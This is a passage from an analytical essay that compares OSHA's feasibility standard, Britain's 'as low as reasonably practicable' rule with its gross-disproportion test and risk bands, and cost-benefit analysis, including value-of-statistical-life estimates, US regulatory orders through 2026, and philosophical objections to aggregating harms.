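This is the best reply to the charge of over-regulation, but it changes the standard. Waisman accepts that a precaution is unjustified if it costs each customer more than the reduction in risk is worth to each worker, though he expects such cases to be rare. He also gives some weight to total costs and benefits, and notes that in his example the cost is less than twice the benefit. With fifty million customers instead of five million, the same $20 charge would total $1 billion a year, or $100m for each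 death prevented. Each customer would still pay only $20, but the waste would be much harder to defend.

The small costs of many separate rules can also add up to a large one. Driesen suggests that legislators look back at the combined cost of whole regulatory programmes, which seems sensible, but OSHA screens one rule at a time. So the objection about over-regulation still applies to very expensive precautions that achieve little. In such cases, the British ALARP rule lets employers stop reducing a risk when the cost is grossly disproportionate to the gain.

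### Whether it demands too little

Masur and Posner's other example is a rule on pollution from 158 pulp and paper mills. The EPA chose an option it expected to close two mills and rejected others expected to close four or nine. Driesen argues for regulating up to the point of "widespread" closures, but concedes the word is vague. He suggests that legislators could set a figure, such as 10 percent of plants. The EPA could have chosen the option with nine closures under that limit, because nine is less than 6 percent of the mills.

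A regulator can also influence the result by defining the industry broadly or narrowly. Driesen replies that cost-benefit analysis has the same problem. In 1991, for example, a federal court overturned an EPA ban on most asbestos products. The ban as a whole cost about $2m to $4m for each life saved, but the court criticised the EPA for spending $43m to $76m per life on asbestos pipe alone.

Masur and Posner also doubt that plant closures matter so much, since workers may transfer to other plants or find new jobs. Driesen answers with government surveys from 2001 to 2007, in which 43 to 49 percent of the long-term employees who lost their jobs lost them to plant closures. Closures are therefore a serious harm, but they can still do less harm than they prevent. If an industry employed 100 people and killed ten of them a year, few would want to keep it open to save the other 90 jobs.

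Driesen suggests that when one industry cannot afford strict controls, regulators can often compensate by being stricter with others. This works for air pollution, where many factories contribute to the same harm, but stricter controls on a steel mill do not protect a weaver from the dust in a textile mill.

Waisman answers that regulators should stop at the feasible level only if the industry, with its remaining risks, still does more good than harm. That condition is sensible, but OSHA's three steps do not include a test for it, so the objection still holds. Someone would have to assess separately whether the activity should continue at all. The same weakness appeared in the earlier example of a plant that earned $30m a year and caused four deaths, where cost-benefit analysis protected people better.

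The standard also makes a worker's protection depend on the employer's finances. Two workers who face the same risk may receive different protection because one works in a poorer industry, which is awkward for people who defend the standard as fair. Setting the same limit for every industry does not solve the problem. When OSHA set a single limit for most uses of chromium, the thin profits of electroplaters became a reason not to set a stricter limit for any industry. A federal court upheld the limit in 2009.

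Masur and Posner are wrong that the standard has no moral basis. Driesen, Keating and Waisman all give a good reason to care about who bears a burden as well as how large it is. But their arguments support a somewhat different standard from OSHA's, with exceptions for precautions that achieve almost nothing and for industries that do more harm than good.

### How OSHA falls short of its own standard

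OSHA often demands less than the law allows. *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* examines its rules on cadmium, butadiene, chromium and silica, and finds that technology, not cost, determined how low the agency set each limit. Although the courts allow OSHA to set limits that require new technology, it generally relies on well-known controls already in use somewhere in the industry. It gets most of its evidence from surveys and workplace visits, which makes it hard to prove that companies could do much better than they already do.

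OSHA set the limit for butadiene, a gas used to make synthetic rubber, at 1 part per million. It estimated that between 1.3 and 8.1 of every 1,000 workers exposed at that level for 45 years would still die of cancer. Labour unions had asked for a limit of 0.2 parts per million. Complying with OSHA's limit cost no affected industry more than 0.44 percent of its revenue, so the companies could probably have paid for more protection. OSHA called 1 part per million the lowest technologically feasible level but did not explain why it had rejected a lower one.

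OSHA also does not count respirators when it decides what is technologically feasible, yet it requires workers to wear them where ventilation and other controls cannot reduce exposure to the limit. In some cadmium plants, for example, employers only have to reduce the concentration in the air to 15 or 50 micrograms per cubic metre, and workers must wear respirators to reduce their exposure to the limit of 5. The note argues that OSHA either is breaking the law by ignoring a technology it knows to be feasible, or has more freedom to decide what "feasible" means than most people realise.

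OSHA has good reasons to prefer ventilation, which cleans the air for everyone. Respirators are uncomfortable and make it harder to talk and work. But these burdens are small compared with lung cancer. A chromium limit of 1 instead of 5 would have raised the share of exposed workers who needed respirators from 3.5 to 9.5 percent, or by roughly 33,000 people. It would also have cut the estimated deaths among workers exposed at the limit by about four-fifths. By Keating's test of comparable importance, discomfort is a poor reason to accept the higher risk.

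OSHA may also have to choose between writing stricter rules and writing more of them. The 1981 article *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* argued that regulating more substances less strictly would probably prevent deaths at a lower average cost, and that the cotton dust ruling might therefore end up harming workers' health. OSHA has been slow. Scientific and regulatory bodies had recognised hexavalent chromium as a carcinogen by the late 1980s, but OSHA did not tighten its limit until 2006. Its 1971 limit on silica dust, which scars the lungs, lasted until 2016. Strictness may not be the main cause of these delays, since OSHA would have to visit workplaces and gather evidence for a laxer limit too. Weaker rules would help workers overall only if they were much quicker to write and OSHA used the time saved to regulate other substances.

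## Reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable

British law lets an employer reject a precaution because of its cost, but only if the cost is far greater than the benefit. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually call this reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The rule usually falls between the American feasibility standard, which does not weigh costs against benefits, and the cost-justified standard, which rules out a precaution if its cost is even slightly greater than its benefit.

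### Edwards and gross disproportion

The leading case is Edwards v. National Coal Board (1949), which a miner's widow brought. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), the Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every underground travelling road secure. An owner who failed to do so was liable unless they could prove that avoiding the failure had not been reasonably practicable.

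Lord Justice Asquith said that "reasonably practicable" was a narrower term than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could leave out a precaution only by proving that these were in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, "the less will be the weight to be given to the factor of cost".

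The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, interprets these judgments as favouring safety. If several options pass the test, HSE expects the employer to choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is significantly cheaper.

HSE also ignores whether a particular employer can afford a precaution, because it wants to treat all companies alike. This avoids one weakness of the feasibility standard, under which workers in a poor industry may get less protection than workers in a rich one. Some inequality remains, because adding a safety device to an old plant often costs more than designing it into a new one, and HSE accepts that the old plant may end up with a higher residual risk. HSE's approach also resembles the feasibility standard when a business could not achieve its essential purpose without a certain dangerous design. HSE may then be unable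 to reject the design, and can only ask how to make it as safe as practicable. It expects such cases to be rare.

### The three bands

If regulators only weighed costs against benefits, they would have to allow a very high risk whenever reducing it was expensive enough. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) therefore adds an upper limit. It identifies three "pure" criteria that regulators use, which roughly resemble Keating's three standards, and finds fault with each:

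- **Equity:** Everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, whatever the benefits of the activity. In practice, this can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases.
- **Utility:** The benefits of a precaution must bear a certain relation to its costs. This sets no upper limit on risk.
- **Technology:** Companies must use state-of-the-art controls. Taken literally, this would make furniture factories adopt the clean rooms of medicine factories.

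HSE combines the three criteria in a framework with three bands, which it first developed for nuclear power stations in 1988. The figures are annual risks of death for one person.

| Band | Workers | Public | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until it is ALARP, and review it periodically |
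| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a reasonably practicable precaution is available |

HSE calls these figures guidelines and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite", because it derived them from the activities that are hardest to control. In 1999–2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died in accidents at work. HSE would, however, call the risk to American chromium workers unacceptable at an exposure limit of 10 micrograms, where it is 1 in 769 a year. At OSHA's limit of 5 micrograms, the yearly risk is 1 in 1,521, just inside the tolerable band.

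The lowest band differs from an American safe level because employers must still take reasonably practicable precautions. The chemical plant described earlier, for example, would have to install the cheap fifth control that it could leave out under the safe-level standard.

### Accidents that kill many people

HSE also proposes treating the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from studies of Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk barely tolerable after improvements.

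This limit can be much stricter than the one for individuals. Suppose an explosion that would kill 50 of a site's 5,000 neighbours has exactly a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening each year. Each neighbour then has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying in it each year, which is a fiftieth of the individual limit for the public. The expected toll is 0.01 deaths a year, the same as at the chemical plant after control D. Yet any increase in the chance of an explosion would make the site's risk intolerable.

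HSE's reason is that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one person each. It warns that the limit may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

Cost influences some of the numerical limits too. HSE advises against most new housing near hazardous chemical plants if a resident's annual risk of death would exceed 10 in a million, a tenth of the general limit for the public. This limit is stricter partly because refusing permission for new houses is cheaper than making an existing site safer.

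### How much more than the benefit

Suppose a factory could install ventilation that would cost £600,000 a year and prevent one worker's death every ten years on average. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2m, the benefit is £200,000 a year. The ventilation costs three times that, so a cost-benefit analyst would reject it.

A British inspector might still require the ventilation. Neither the courts nor HSE has given a formula for when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit, but HSE has published rules of thumb, which its nuclear inspectors took from its submission to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. They multiply the benefit of a safety measure by a disproportion factor to find the most an employer may have to spend on it. The factor is up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it is 2 when the risk is low and 10 when it is high.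 The ventilation is therefore at the limit of what the factory must install for its workers. If it protected the public instead, the factory could refuse to install it when the risk was low, but not when the risk was high.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives a longer example. A chemical plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. HSE values these casualties at about £37m in 2003 prices. Multiplying that value by the annual chance and by the plant's 25-year life gives an expected harm of £9,283. Because the consequences are so severe, HSE multiplies this by 10 and concludes that the company might reasonably have to spend about £93,000 to eliminate the risk.

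Even with the largest factor, the answer depends mostly on the estimated probability. If the true chance of an explosion were 1 in 1,000, the expected harm would be a hundred times greater. HSE accepts that some estimates could be wrong by a factor of three or more. If a precaution's ratio of cost to benefit exceeds the disproportion factor by less than a factor of three, HSE does not regard the result as compelling unless the company used cautious figures.

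Most decisions do not involve such calculations. According to the UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, nuclear companies usually show that a risk is ALARP by following established good practice. HSE does not let a company rely on cost-benefit analysis alone, or use it to justify doing less than good practice requires. ORR, the rail regulator, says a company must judge a precaution for each piece of equipment separately, so it cannot refuse to fit a proportionate guard to one machine on the grounds that it owns hundreds of similar machines.

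### The chemical plant under British rules

The table applies HSE's bands and the disproportion test to the plant with four controls, valuing each death prevented at $12m. The people at risk are members of the public.

| Control added | Cost as a multiple of benefit | Annual risk per person afterwards | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable |
| A | 0.3 | 1 in 2,500 | Unacceptable |
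| B | 1.25 | 1 in 5,000 | Unacceptable |
| C | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 | Tolerable |
| D | 370 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Edge of broadly acceptable |

An inspector considering the controls one at a time would require A, B and C but not D, whose cost is grossly disproportionate. OSHA's approach gives the same result, but only because this plant is profitable. If it earned only $80m a year, the feasibility standard would require only A and B, but HSE would still require C, and the plant would have to close if its owners could not pay. The same applies to the earlier plant that earned $30m a year, which the feasibility standard would have left open. So although ALARP usually falls between feasibility and cost-justification, it can be stricter than both when an industry is poor and dangerous.

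The reasonably practicable standard is more lenient than feasibility when an industry is rich and a precaution achieves little. In Waisman's example of a $20 charge to each customer, the total cost was 1.7 times the benefit, so the precaution would be justified if costs of up to 3 times the benefit were acceptable. With ten times as many customers paying the same charge, the cost would be 17 times the benefit, and the employers could refuse to take the precaution.

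### "As far as possible" in Europe

European law required manufacturers of medical devices to reduce risks "as far as possible". Under the international standard for managing these risks, this meant much the same as ALARP, so manufacturers could consider cost while giving safety extra weight. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes how the European Commission objected to this interpretation in 2010. The standards body then clarified that manufacturers in Europe had to reduce all risks "without there being room for economic considerations".

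Device certifiers reported that they were now unsure "where to stop reducing risk" before a product could go on sale. Companies can nearly always add another test or alarm. Some consultants advised companies wanting to consider the economic impact of risk to "create a separate document for that purpose". In practice, certifiers came to accept state-of-the-art precautions as evidence that a company had done everything possible, but Fraser and Bello y Villarino think this standard meant something closer to ordinary good practice in the industry.

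They conclude that the strict wording encouraged companies to hide their cost-benefit analyses and to choose a stopping point without giving a principled reason. The evidence for the uncertainty is good, since it came from the certifiers, but the evidence for concealment is weaker. The consultants also mentioned tracking "business risks", which a company might keep out of a patient-safety file for innocent reasons, and it is unclear from their advice how many companies followed it or whether any device became less safe.

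Another problem was that the Commission's interpretation excluded cost without setting a point at which companies could stop reducing risk. The safe-level and feasibility standards do not weigh costs against benefits either, but each has such a point. Under the Commission's interpretation, companies had to decide for themselves when to stop, and they had a financial interest in that decision.

The EU's medical devices regulation of 2017 later limited what "as far as possible" means. Manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio", so they need not, for example, make an electric surgical tool safer by reducing its power until it no longer works. The Commission borrowed the words "as far as possible" for its 2021 draft of Article 9 of the EU's AI Act but left out this definition.

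### Who decides what is gross

The main criticism of ALARP is that the size of the disproportion factor depends on judgement. Choosing 10 instead of 2 can require an employer to spend up to five times as much to reduce the same risk, and HSE's figures come from its own submission about one nuclear power station. The test's legal basis is also open to dispute. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) discusses Baker v Quantum, a 2011 Supreme Court case in which the leading judgment called gross disproportion an "unjustified gloss" on the law.

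Choosing the starting point also requires judgement. HSE generally tells inspectors to compare each option with the present situation. If the chemical plant had no controls yet, installing all four at once would cost $490m a year and prevent about $120m worth of harm. The cost would be four times the benefit, within the factor of 10 for high risks to the public, even though D on its own costs 370 times the value of the harm it prevents. A sensible inspector would presumably assess D separately, but the disproportion factor does not determine whether they should.

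Critics in the nuclear industry say that this vagueness makes people too cautious. The interim report of the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), an independent review commissioned by the British government, found that interpretations of "reasonably practicable" encouraged risk aversion and a reluctance to challenge decisions. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) gives the example of a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites. The average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. The government argues that this target leads regulators to impose expensive upgrades with no health benefit.

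The government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, with a consultation by summer 2026, and to have an expert panel clarify the three bands. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that some of the promised clarifications on risk definitions were more than 90 days late by the end of September. HSE has also been reviewing its general ALARP guidelines for inspectors, but does not intend to change the principles behind the bands.

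Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that people will disagree about how to weigh costs against safety. They reply that somebody has to make this judgement under any workable rule, and that it is better to make it openly, with regulators and the people affected taking part. This is a strong argument against a rule like the Commission's, which left the decision to companies and discouraged them from explaining it. But it doesn't show that 3 or 10 is the right factor, and it works only if companies or regulators publish their reasoning. HSE published its reasoning in the explosion example, so anyone who thinks a factor of 10 is too low for 20 deaths can recalculate the £93,000 with a higher one.

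## The case for weighing costs against benefits

British inspectors can require a precaution that costs several times as much as the harm it prevents. The cost-justified standard requires a precaution only if it costs no more than the harm it prevents. Defenders of this standard argue that spending more than that on safety leaves society worse off.

### Deriving the stopping point

Let x be the amount spent on precautions, and H(x) the money value of the harm that people should still expect afterwards. The total cost of the risk is

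C(x) = x + H(x)

As x rises, H(x) falls, usually by less each time, because engineers tend to start with the precautions that prevent the most harm per dollar. C is lowest where H′(x) = −1, the point at which the last dollar spent prevents exactly one dollar of harm. A regulator who stops earlier misses precautions that would prevent more harm than they cost, while one who continues past this point spends more on each further precaution than the harm it prevents. Waisman (2014), in *Reasonable Precaution for the Individual*, traces the idea to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who wanted the law to "reduce the sum of the costs of accidents and the costs of avoiding accidents".

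The table works this out for the chemical plant with four possible controls, at $12m for each death.

| Controls installed | Yearly cost of controls | Yearly value of remaining deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $120m | $120m |
| A | $20m | $48m | $68m |
| A and B | $50m | $24m | $74m |
| A, B and C | $90m | $1.2m | $91.2m |
| All four | $490m | $0.12m | $490.1m |

The total is lowest with control A alone. Removing A would raise it by $52m, and adding B would raise it by $6m.

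Keating accepts that this is "a knockdown argument" on its own terms, but he objects to those terms, particularly to converting deaths into dollars so that the two can be added together.

### Learned Hand's formula

American judges sometimes reason in a similar way about negligence. In 1944 a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while nobody was aboard. Judge Learned Hand, deciding United States v. Carroll Towing Co. in 1947, compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an injury (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). An owner who omits the precaution is negligent if B < PL.

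Suppose an unattended barge has a 5 percent chance of breaking loose over a winter and would then do $200,000 of damage, an expected loss of $10,000. If an attendant costs $8,000 and would prevent every accident, the owner is negligent not to hire one. But if an attendant would only reduce the chance to 2 percent, hiring one prevents $6,000 of expected loss, and the owner may reasonably choose not to. Hand's formula does not make this distinction explicit, so legal economists such as William Landes and Richard Posner restate it in marginal terms, comparing the extra cost of each precaution with the extra harm it prevents.

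Waisman points out that most American courts still ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, and that no exact rule for answering this is generally accepted. Most courts do agree with Hand that the burden of a precaution matters.

### Putting a price on a small risk of death

A life has no market price, as a barge does, so economists look at how people exchange small risks for money. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one pays $1,400 more a year and carries an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year. If 10,000 people do the riskier job, about one more of them will die each year, and together they will earn an extra $14m. The value of a statistical life is the extra pay divided by the extra risk, or $1,400 ÷ 0.0001 = $14m.

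Purchases of smoke detectors and car safety features provide similar evidence, although a buyer may value the protection at more than its price. Economists also use surveys. In an example from EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to reduce their risk of dying that year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10m to prevent one expected death.

US agencies differ in the value they assign to a statistical life. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with values updated since, gives $14.2m for analyses in 2025 dollars. EPA (2024) recommends $10.7m in 2022 dollars, compared with the Department of Transportation's $12.5m for that year. The EPA's figure is the average of estimates that vary widely, with a standard deviation of $7.2m. At a value one standard deviation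 above the average, $17.9m, the plant's control B would be worth installing. Viscusi, in *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life*, found that selective reporting had biased the published estimates, and calculated a corrected mean of $8.1m.

The value placed on a death can decide the result of a cost-benefit analysis. In the 1970s a Ford report, which later came out in a lawsuit over fires in the Ford Pinto, considered a device to prevent fuel-tank fires. As Waisman recounts, the device would have cost $11 a vehicle, or $137m in total, and prevented 180 deaths and 180 serious burns. Ford valued a death at $200,000 and put the whole benefit at $49.5m. With Ford's other figures unchanged, the device would have been worth fitting if a death were valued at more than about $690,000. Today's official values are well above that, even after adjusting for inflation. The case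 is at least as good an example of valuing a death too low as it is of cost-benefit analysis being callous, which is what many people remember it as proving.

The name "value of a statistical life" is also misleading. The figure is based on evidence about small risks, and the EPA's rules typically reduce a person's risk by no more than 1 in 1,000 a year. The figure does not measure what anyone would pay to escape certain death, or what a particular person's life is worth to them or their family. The EPA once proposed calling it the "value of mortality risk reduction" and quoting it per one-in-a-million reduction in risk, which would be $14.20 at the transport department's figure. The standard figure leaves out any extra dread of cancer and what people would pay to protect others. Wages are also imperfect evidence, because workers who don't know about a danger, or have no other job to go to,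 may accept it for very little extra pay.

### From Reagan's order to Michigan v. EPA

Congress has seldom required cost-benefit analysis. According to the EPA, the Safe Drinking Water Act is the only federal environmental statute that explicitly calls for a formal one. The method spread mainly because presidents ordered agencies to use it.

Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12291 of 1981 barred agencies from regulating unless the potential benefits would "outweigh the potential costs to society", and required them to choose objectives that would "maximize the net benefits to society" (Reagan Library text). Bill Clinton replaced it in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, under which the benefits must "justify" the costs. Clinton's order also required agencies to consider costs and benefits that are hard to quantify (McCabe 2026, *EPA’s new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a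 sledgehammer*). Both orders applied only as far as the law allowed, so neither could override a statute that set a safe-level or feasibility standard.

In Michigan v. EPA (2015), the Supreme Court considered the EPA's decision to regulate mercury and other hazardous pollutants from power plants. The Clean Air Act let the agency do so if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary", and the EPA had made that finding without considering cost. It estimated that its rule would cost $9.6 billion a year. It could quantify only $4 million to $6 million a year in benefits from reducing the hazardous pollutants themselves, but the same controls would also reduce fine particles and other pollution, which raised the total benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion. The Court ruled that an agency could not reasonably call a regulation "appropriate" while ignoring its cost.

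Keating reads the ruling as apparently creating a presumption that rational regulation requires cost-benefit analysis. The holding was narrower. The Court said it was not requiring the EPA to assign a monetary value to every advantage and disadvantage. The National Law Review's *The EPA’s MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026) adds that the Court left open whether the benefits from other pollutants should count. The Court also left in place the Whitman decision on national air quality limits.

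### What US policy requires in 2026

Clinton's order is still in force. The White House budget office's *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review* lists a proposed rule that the office received for review under the order in August 2026. Formally, agencies must still show that the benefits of a major regulation justify its costs.

Newer orders have pushed the cost-benefit test aside. President Trump's order of January 2025, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), requires agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and to offset the new regulation's costs with savings from the repeals. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, argue that this effectively replaces the cost-benefit test with a comparison of costs alone. A White House memo of October 2025 cut the review time for most deregulatory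 rules from 90 days to 28. Agencies also no longer have to quantify some benefits of deregulation, including increases in "private freedom", according to The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025).

In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that its earlier analyses had given the public "false precision and confidence". In February the agency repealed its 2024 mercury amendments and reported savings of $69m to $78m a year, but put no money value on the health benefits lost. States and environmental groups have challenged the repeal in court. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) notes that the Clean Air Act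 largely requires the EPA to set limits without weighing costs against monetised health benefits, so the change does not alter the agency's duties under the Act.

None of these changes applies the cost-justified standard, which counts benefits as well as costs. If the chemical plant no longer had to run control A, an agency that counts only costs would record a gain of $20m a year, while a cost-benefit analyst would record a net loss of $52m. Before most of these changes, Masur and Posner (2017) wrote in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Judicial Role* that cost-benefit analysis "is not a one-way ticket to the night watchman state", and argued that courts should also strike down a deregulatory rule that does more harm than good.

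### The defenders' arguments

The legal scholar Peter Schuck calls cost-benefit analysis "simply rationality in the service of sound policy". Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations from 2009 to 2012, thinks "evidence-based, data-driven regulation" is impossible without assessing both costs and benefits. Keating quotes both as examples of the view he opposes. Several separate arguments lie behind such statements.

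One reason to weigh costs against benefits is opportunity cost. The economist Robert Solow defined the cost of a good thing as the other good thing people must give up to get it. At the chemical plant, control D costs $400m a year and prevents 0.09 deaths. If other factories could prevent deaths as cheaply as control A does, the $400m would prevent 120 deaths there. Someone who insists on D because life is precious should be troubled by those 120 deaths.

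This argument is very persuasive when one body controls the money, as when a roads department divides a fixed safety budget between junctions. It is less persuasive for regulation, because OSHA cannot take $400m from a chemical company and spend it on machine guards elsewhere. If the agency does not require D, the company keeps the money, and its owners or customers spend it as they like. Some of that spending will improve health, since richer people tend to live longer, but we can't assume it will save 120 lives.

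Precautions can also be dangerous. When a federal court overturned the EPA's asbestos ban in 1991, it criticised the agency for not properly studying whether cars with substitute brakes would crash more often. A cost-benefit analyst has to subtract any extra crash deaths from the lives saved. But a regulator who considers only health can do this too. In 1999 another federal court told the EPA to consider, when setting its ozone limit, that ground-level ozone shields people from some ultraviolet light.

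The argument about discipline is better supported. Masur and Posner observe that an official can defend any pollution rule by saying that pollution is harmful and less harm is good. A judge can do little to test such a statement. A non-specialist can use numbers to check an expert's reasoning, much as a chief executive checks a division head's forecast for a new drug. The numbers also stay on record, so people can compare them with what later happens. This makes it harder for officials to give in to public panic or industry lobbying unnoticed.

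The EPA's recent conduct supports their point. The agency gave no estimate of lost health benefits when it repealed the mercury amendments, so the public has no official figure to compare with the $69m to $78m in savings. According to Slate's *Trump's EPA is using this sneaky tactic* (2026), the agency has also stopped estimating how many lives its air rules save. But the episode also shows that cost-benefit analysis constrains officials only while they accept it. Even a conscientious analyst has a lot of discretion, as OSHA's very wide range of estimates for its chromium limit showed.

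The legal scholar Barbara Fried argues that critics of weighing costs against benefits have no alternative to offer. Almost any useful activity puts somebody at some risk, and Fried thinks a regulator can decide which risks to allow only by adding up gains and losses across people. Waisman quotes her remark that "you cannot beat a bad candidate with no candidate". That was a fair challenge to critics who expressed discomfort but proposed no other standard. It is weaker against the standards in American statutes, since regulators have used them for decades and can say when each one stops requiring further reductions in risk.

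### Vincent v. Lake Erie

The method works best in cases like the storm case mentioned earlier, Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co. (1910). The ship did $500 of damage to the dock in Duluth, Minnesota.

Suppose the ship was worth $100,000 and had a 20 percent chance of sinking if it left. Staying prevented an expected loss of $20,000 at a cost of $500, so the crew made the right decision. The court agreed that it was the right decision but still made the shipowner pay.

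When benefits exceed costs, the people who gain could in principle compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. Economists call this Kaldor-Hicks efficiency, and the EPA describes its own test in these terms. The test does not require anyone to pay. In Vincent the shipowner did pay, so the dock owner could repair the dock and was no worse off. Hand's formula alone would not have required this payment, because the crew were not negligent.

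Compensation worked this well only because the loss was of property. Money cannot restore a worker's damaged lungs, and a person who has died cannot receive it.

### Do lives and goods have a rate of exchange?

Keating argues that cost-benefit analysis treats everything people value as market goods that trade against each other at some price. He cites Immanuel Kant's claim that rational beings have a dignity "above all price". He takes this to mean that prices are the wrong way to value a person, not that a life is worth an infinite amount of money, which would make every risk intolerable.

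Defenders can answer that people routinely trade safety for money. They take dangerous jobs for higher pay and buy cars without every safety feature. An agency that uses the value of a statistical life is only pricing small risks in the way people already do. Refusing to name a price doesn't remove the trade-off. A regulator who requires control C at $21 million for each death prevented, but not D at $4.4 billion, has acted as if a life were worth something between those amounts.

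The last point is arithmetically correct, but under the feasibility standard the regulator decides how far to reduce the risk by looking at the plant's profits, and the implied price is only a result of that decision. The point about everyday choices is stronger, though it applies to fewer cases than it seems to. People who go without a smoke detector save money by accepting a risk to themselves, while the chemical plant's owners save money by leaving their neighbours at risk. The plant therefore raises the separate question of whether gains to some people can justify serious harm to others.

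Masur and Posner base cost-benefit analysis on "weak welfarism", the view that people's well-being matters morally but that other things, such as rights, may matter too. The analysis leaves those other things out. Masur and Posner think agencies should very rarely take them into account, while the EPA describes the analysis as one of many inputs, alongside ethics and enforceability. On the EPA's description, Keating could accept the calculation and still reject the conclusion that a regulator must stop at control A.

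### Replies about who gains and who loses

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis counts a dollar the same whoever gains or loses it. One way to change this is to use distributional weights, which multiply each person's gains and losses by a number that is higher for poorer people. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the US government's 2023 guidelines for regulatory analysis included these weights. The guidelines suggested an income elasticity of 1.4, which makes a dollar to someone on half the median income count about 2.6 times as much as a dollar to someone on the median. Trump's order of January 2025 revoked the guidelines and restored the 2003 version.

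Weights account for poverty much better than for the severity of harm. Waisman imagines a city deciding whether to buy safety netting for workers on a new bridge. The netting would save one life, which the city values at $5m, and would cost $10m, or $2 for each of five million residents. The city would buy it if the workers' gains counted at least twice as much as the residents' losses. But if fifty million residents each paid $2, the workers' gains would have to count at least 20 times as much. Whatever the weight, a large enough number of tiny losses can still outweigh a death.

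Other defenders would leave fairness to taxes and benefits, and let regulators concentrate on making total net benefits as large as possible. This works only if governments redistribute the gains. The White House makes that harder in one respect by requiring cost-benefit analysis for tax and benefit rules as well. Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center object that these analyses ignore the distributional goals behind such rules, according to Speck (2026) in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*.

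Defenders of weighing costs against benefits also reply that nearly everyone gains if governments use the method consistently. Suppose each of 100 regulations gives $300 to 60 percent of the population and costs the other 40 percent $200, with the losers chosen at random each time. A typical person would gain $10,000 from all 100, and the chance of ending up worse off would be less than 1 in 10,000. Everyone would therefore have good reason to agree to the method before knowing how any one decision would turn out.

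That argument works well when the losses are small sums of money and fall on different people each time. Industrial risks often fall on the same people year after year. If the chemical plant installs only control A, somebody who lives beside it for 40 years has about a 1.6 percent chance of dying from its emissions. Later regulations cannot make up the loss to those who die, and their neighbours remain exposed to the emissions.

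## Whether benefits to many can justify serious harm to a few

Defenders of the safe-level and feasibility standards object to aggregation (adding up gains and losses across different people), at least when the losses include death or serious injury.

### The separateness of persons

Someone buying a car can reasonably weigh the price of an optional collision-avoidance system against the accidents it would prevent. Keating contrasts this buyer with a man who enjoys danger but hates exertion, and so fits his car with an external fuel tank that could make even a minor collision fatal. The man's taste for risk is not enough to decide whether he may do this, because he also endangers other people.

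A cost-benefit analyst would subtract those people's expected losses from the man's enjoyment. Utilitarianism, the theory that the right choice is the one that produces the most total welfare, uses the same kind of reasoning. The philosopher John Rawls objected that it ignores the distinction between persons. A patient who endures a painful operation to live longer gets something in return for the pain. But if one person endures the pain and another lives longer, the first gets nothing in return, however large the total gain. Philosophers call this point the separateness of persons.

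If gains to some people could never justify losses to others, governments could hardly build a road. But a greater overall benefit does not by itself give the losers a reason to accept their loss.

### The trapped technician

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives the best-known example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Equipment at a television station has fallen on a technician named Jones, who is in agony. His colleagues can free him now only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match that a huge audience is watching. If they wait, he will suffer until the match ends.

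Suppose Jones would pay $1m to be freed at once, and each of 200 million viewers would pay one cent to avoid the interruption. Together the viewers would pay $2m, so a cost-benefit analyst would leave Jones where he is.

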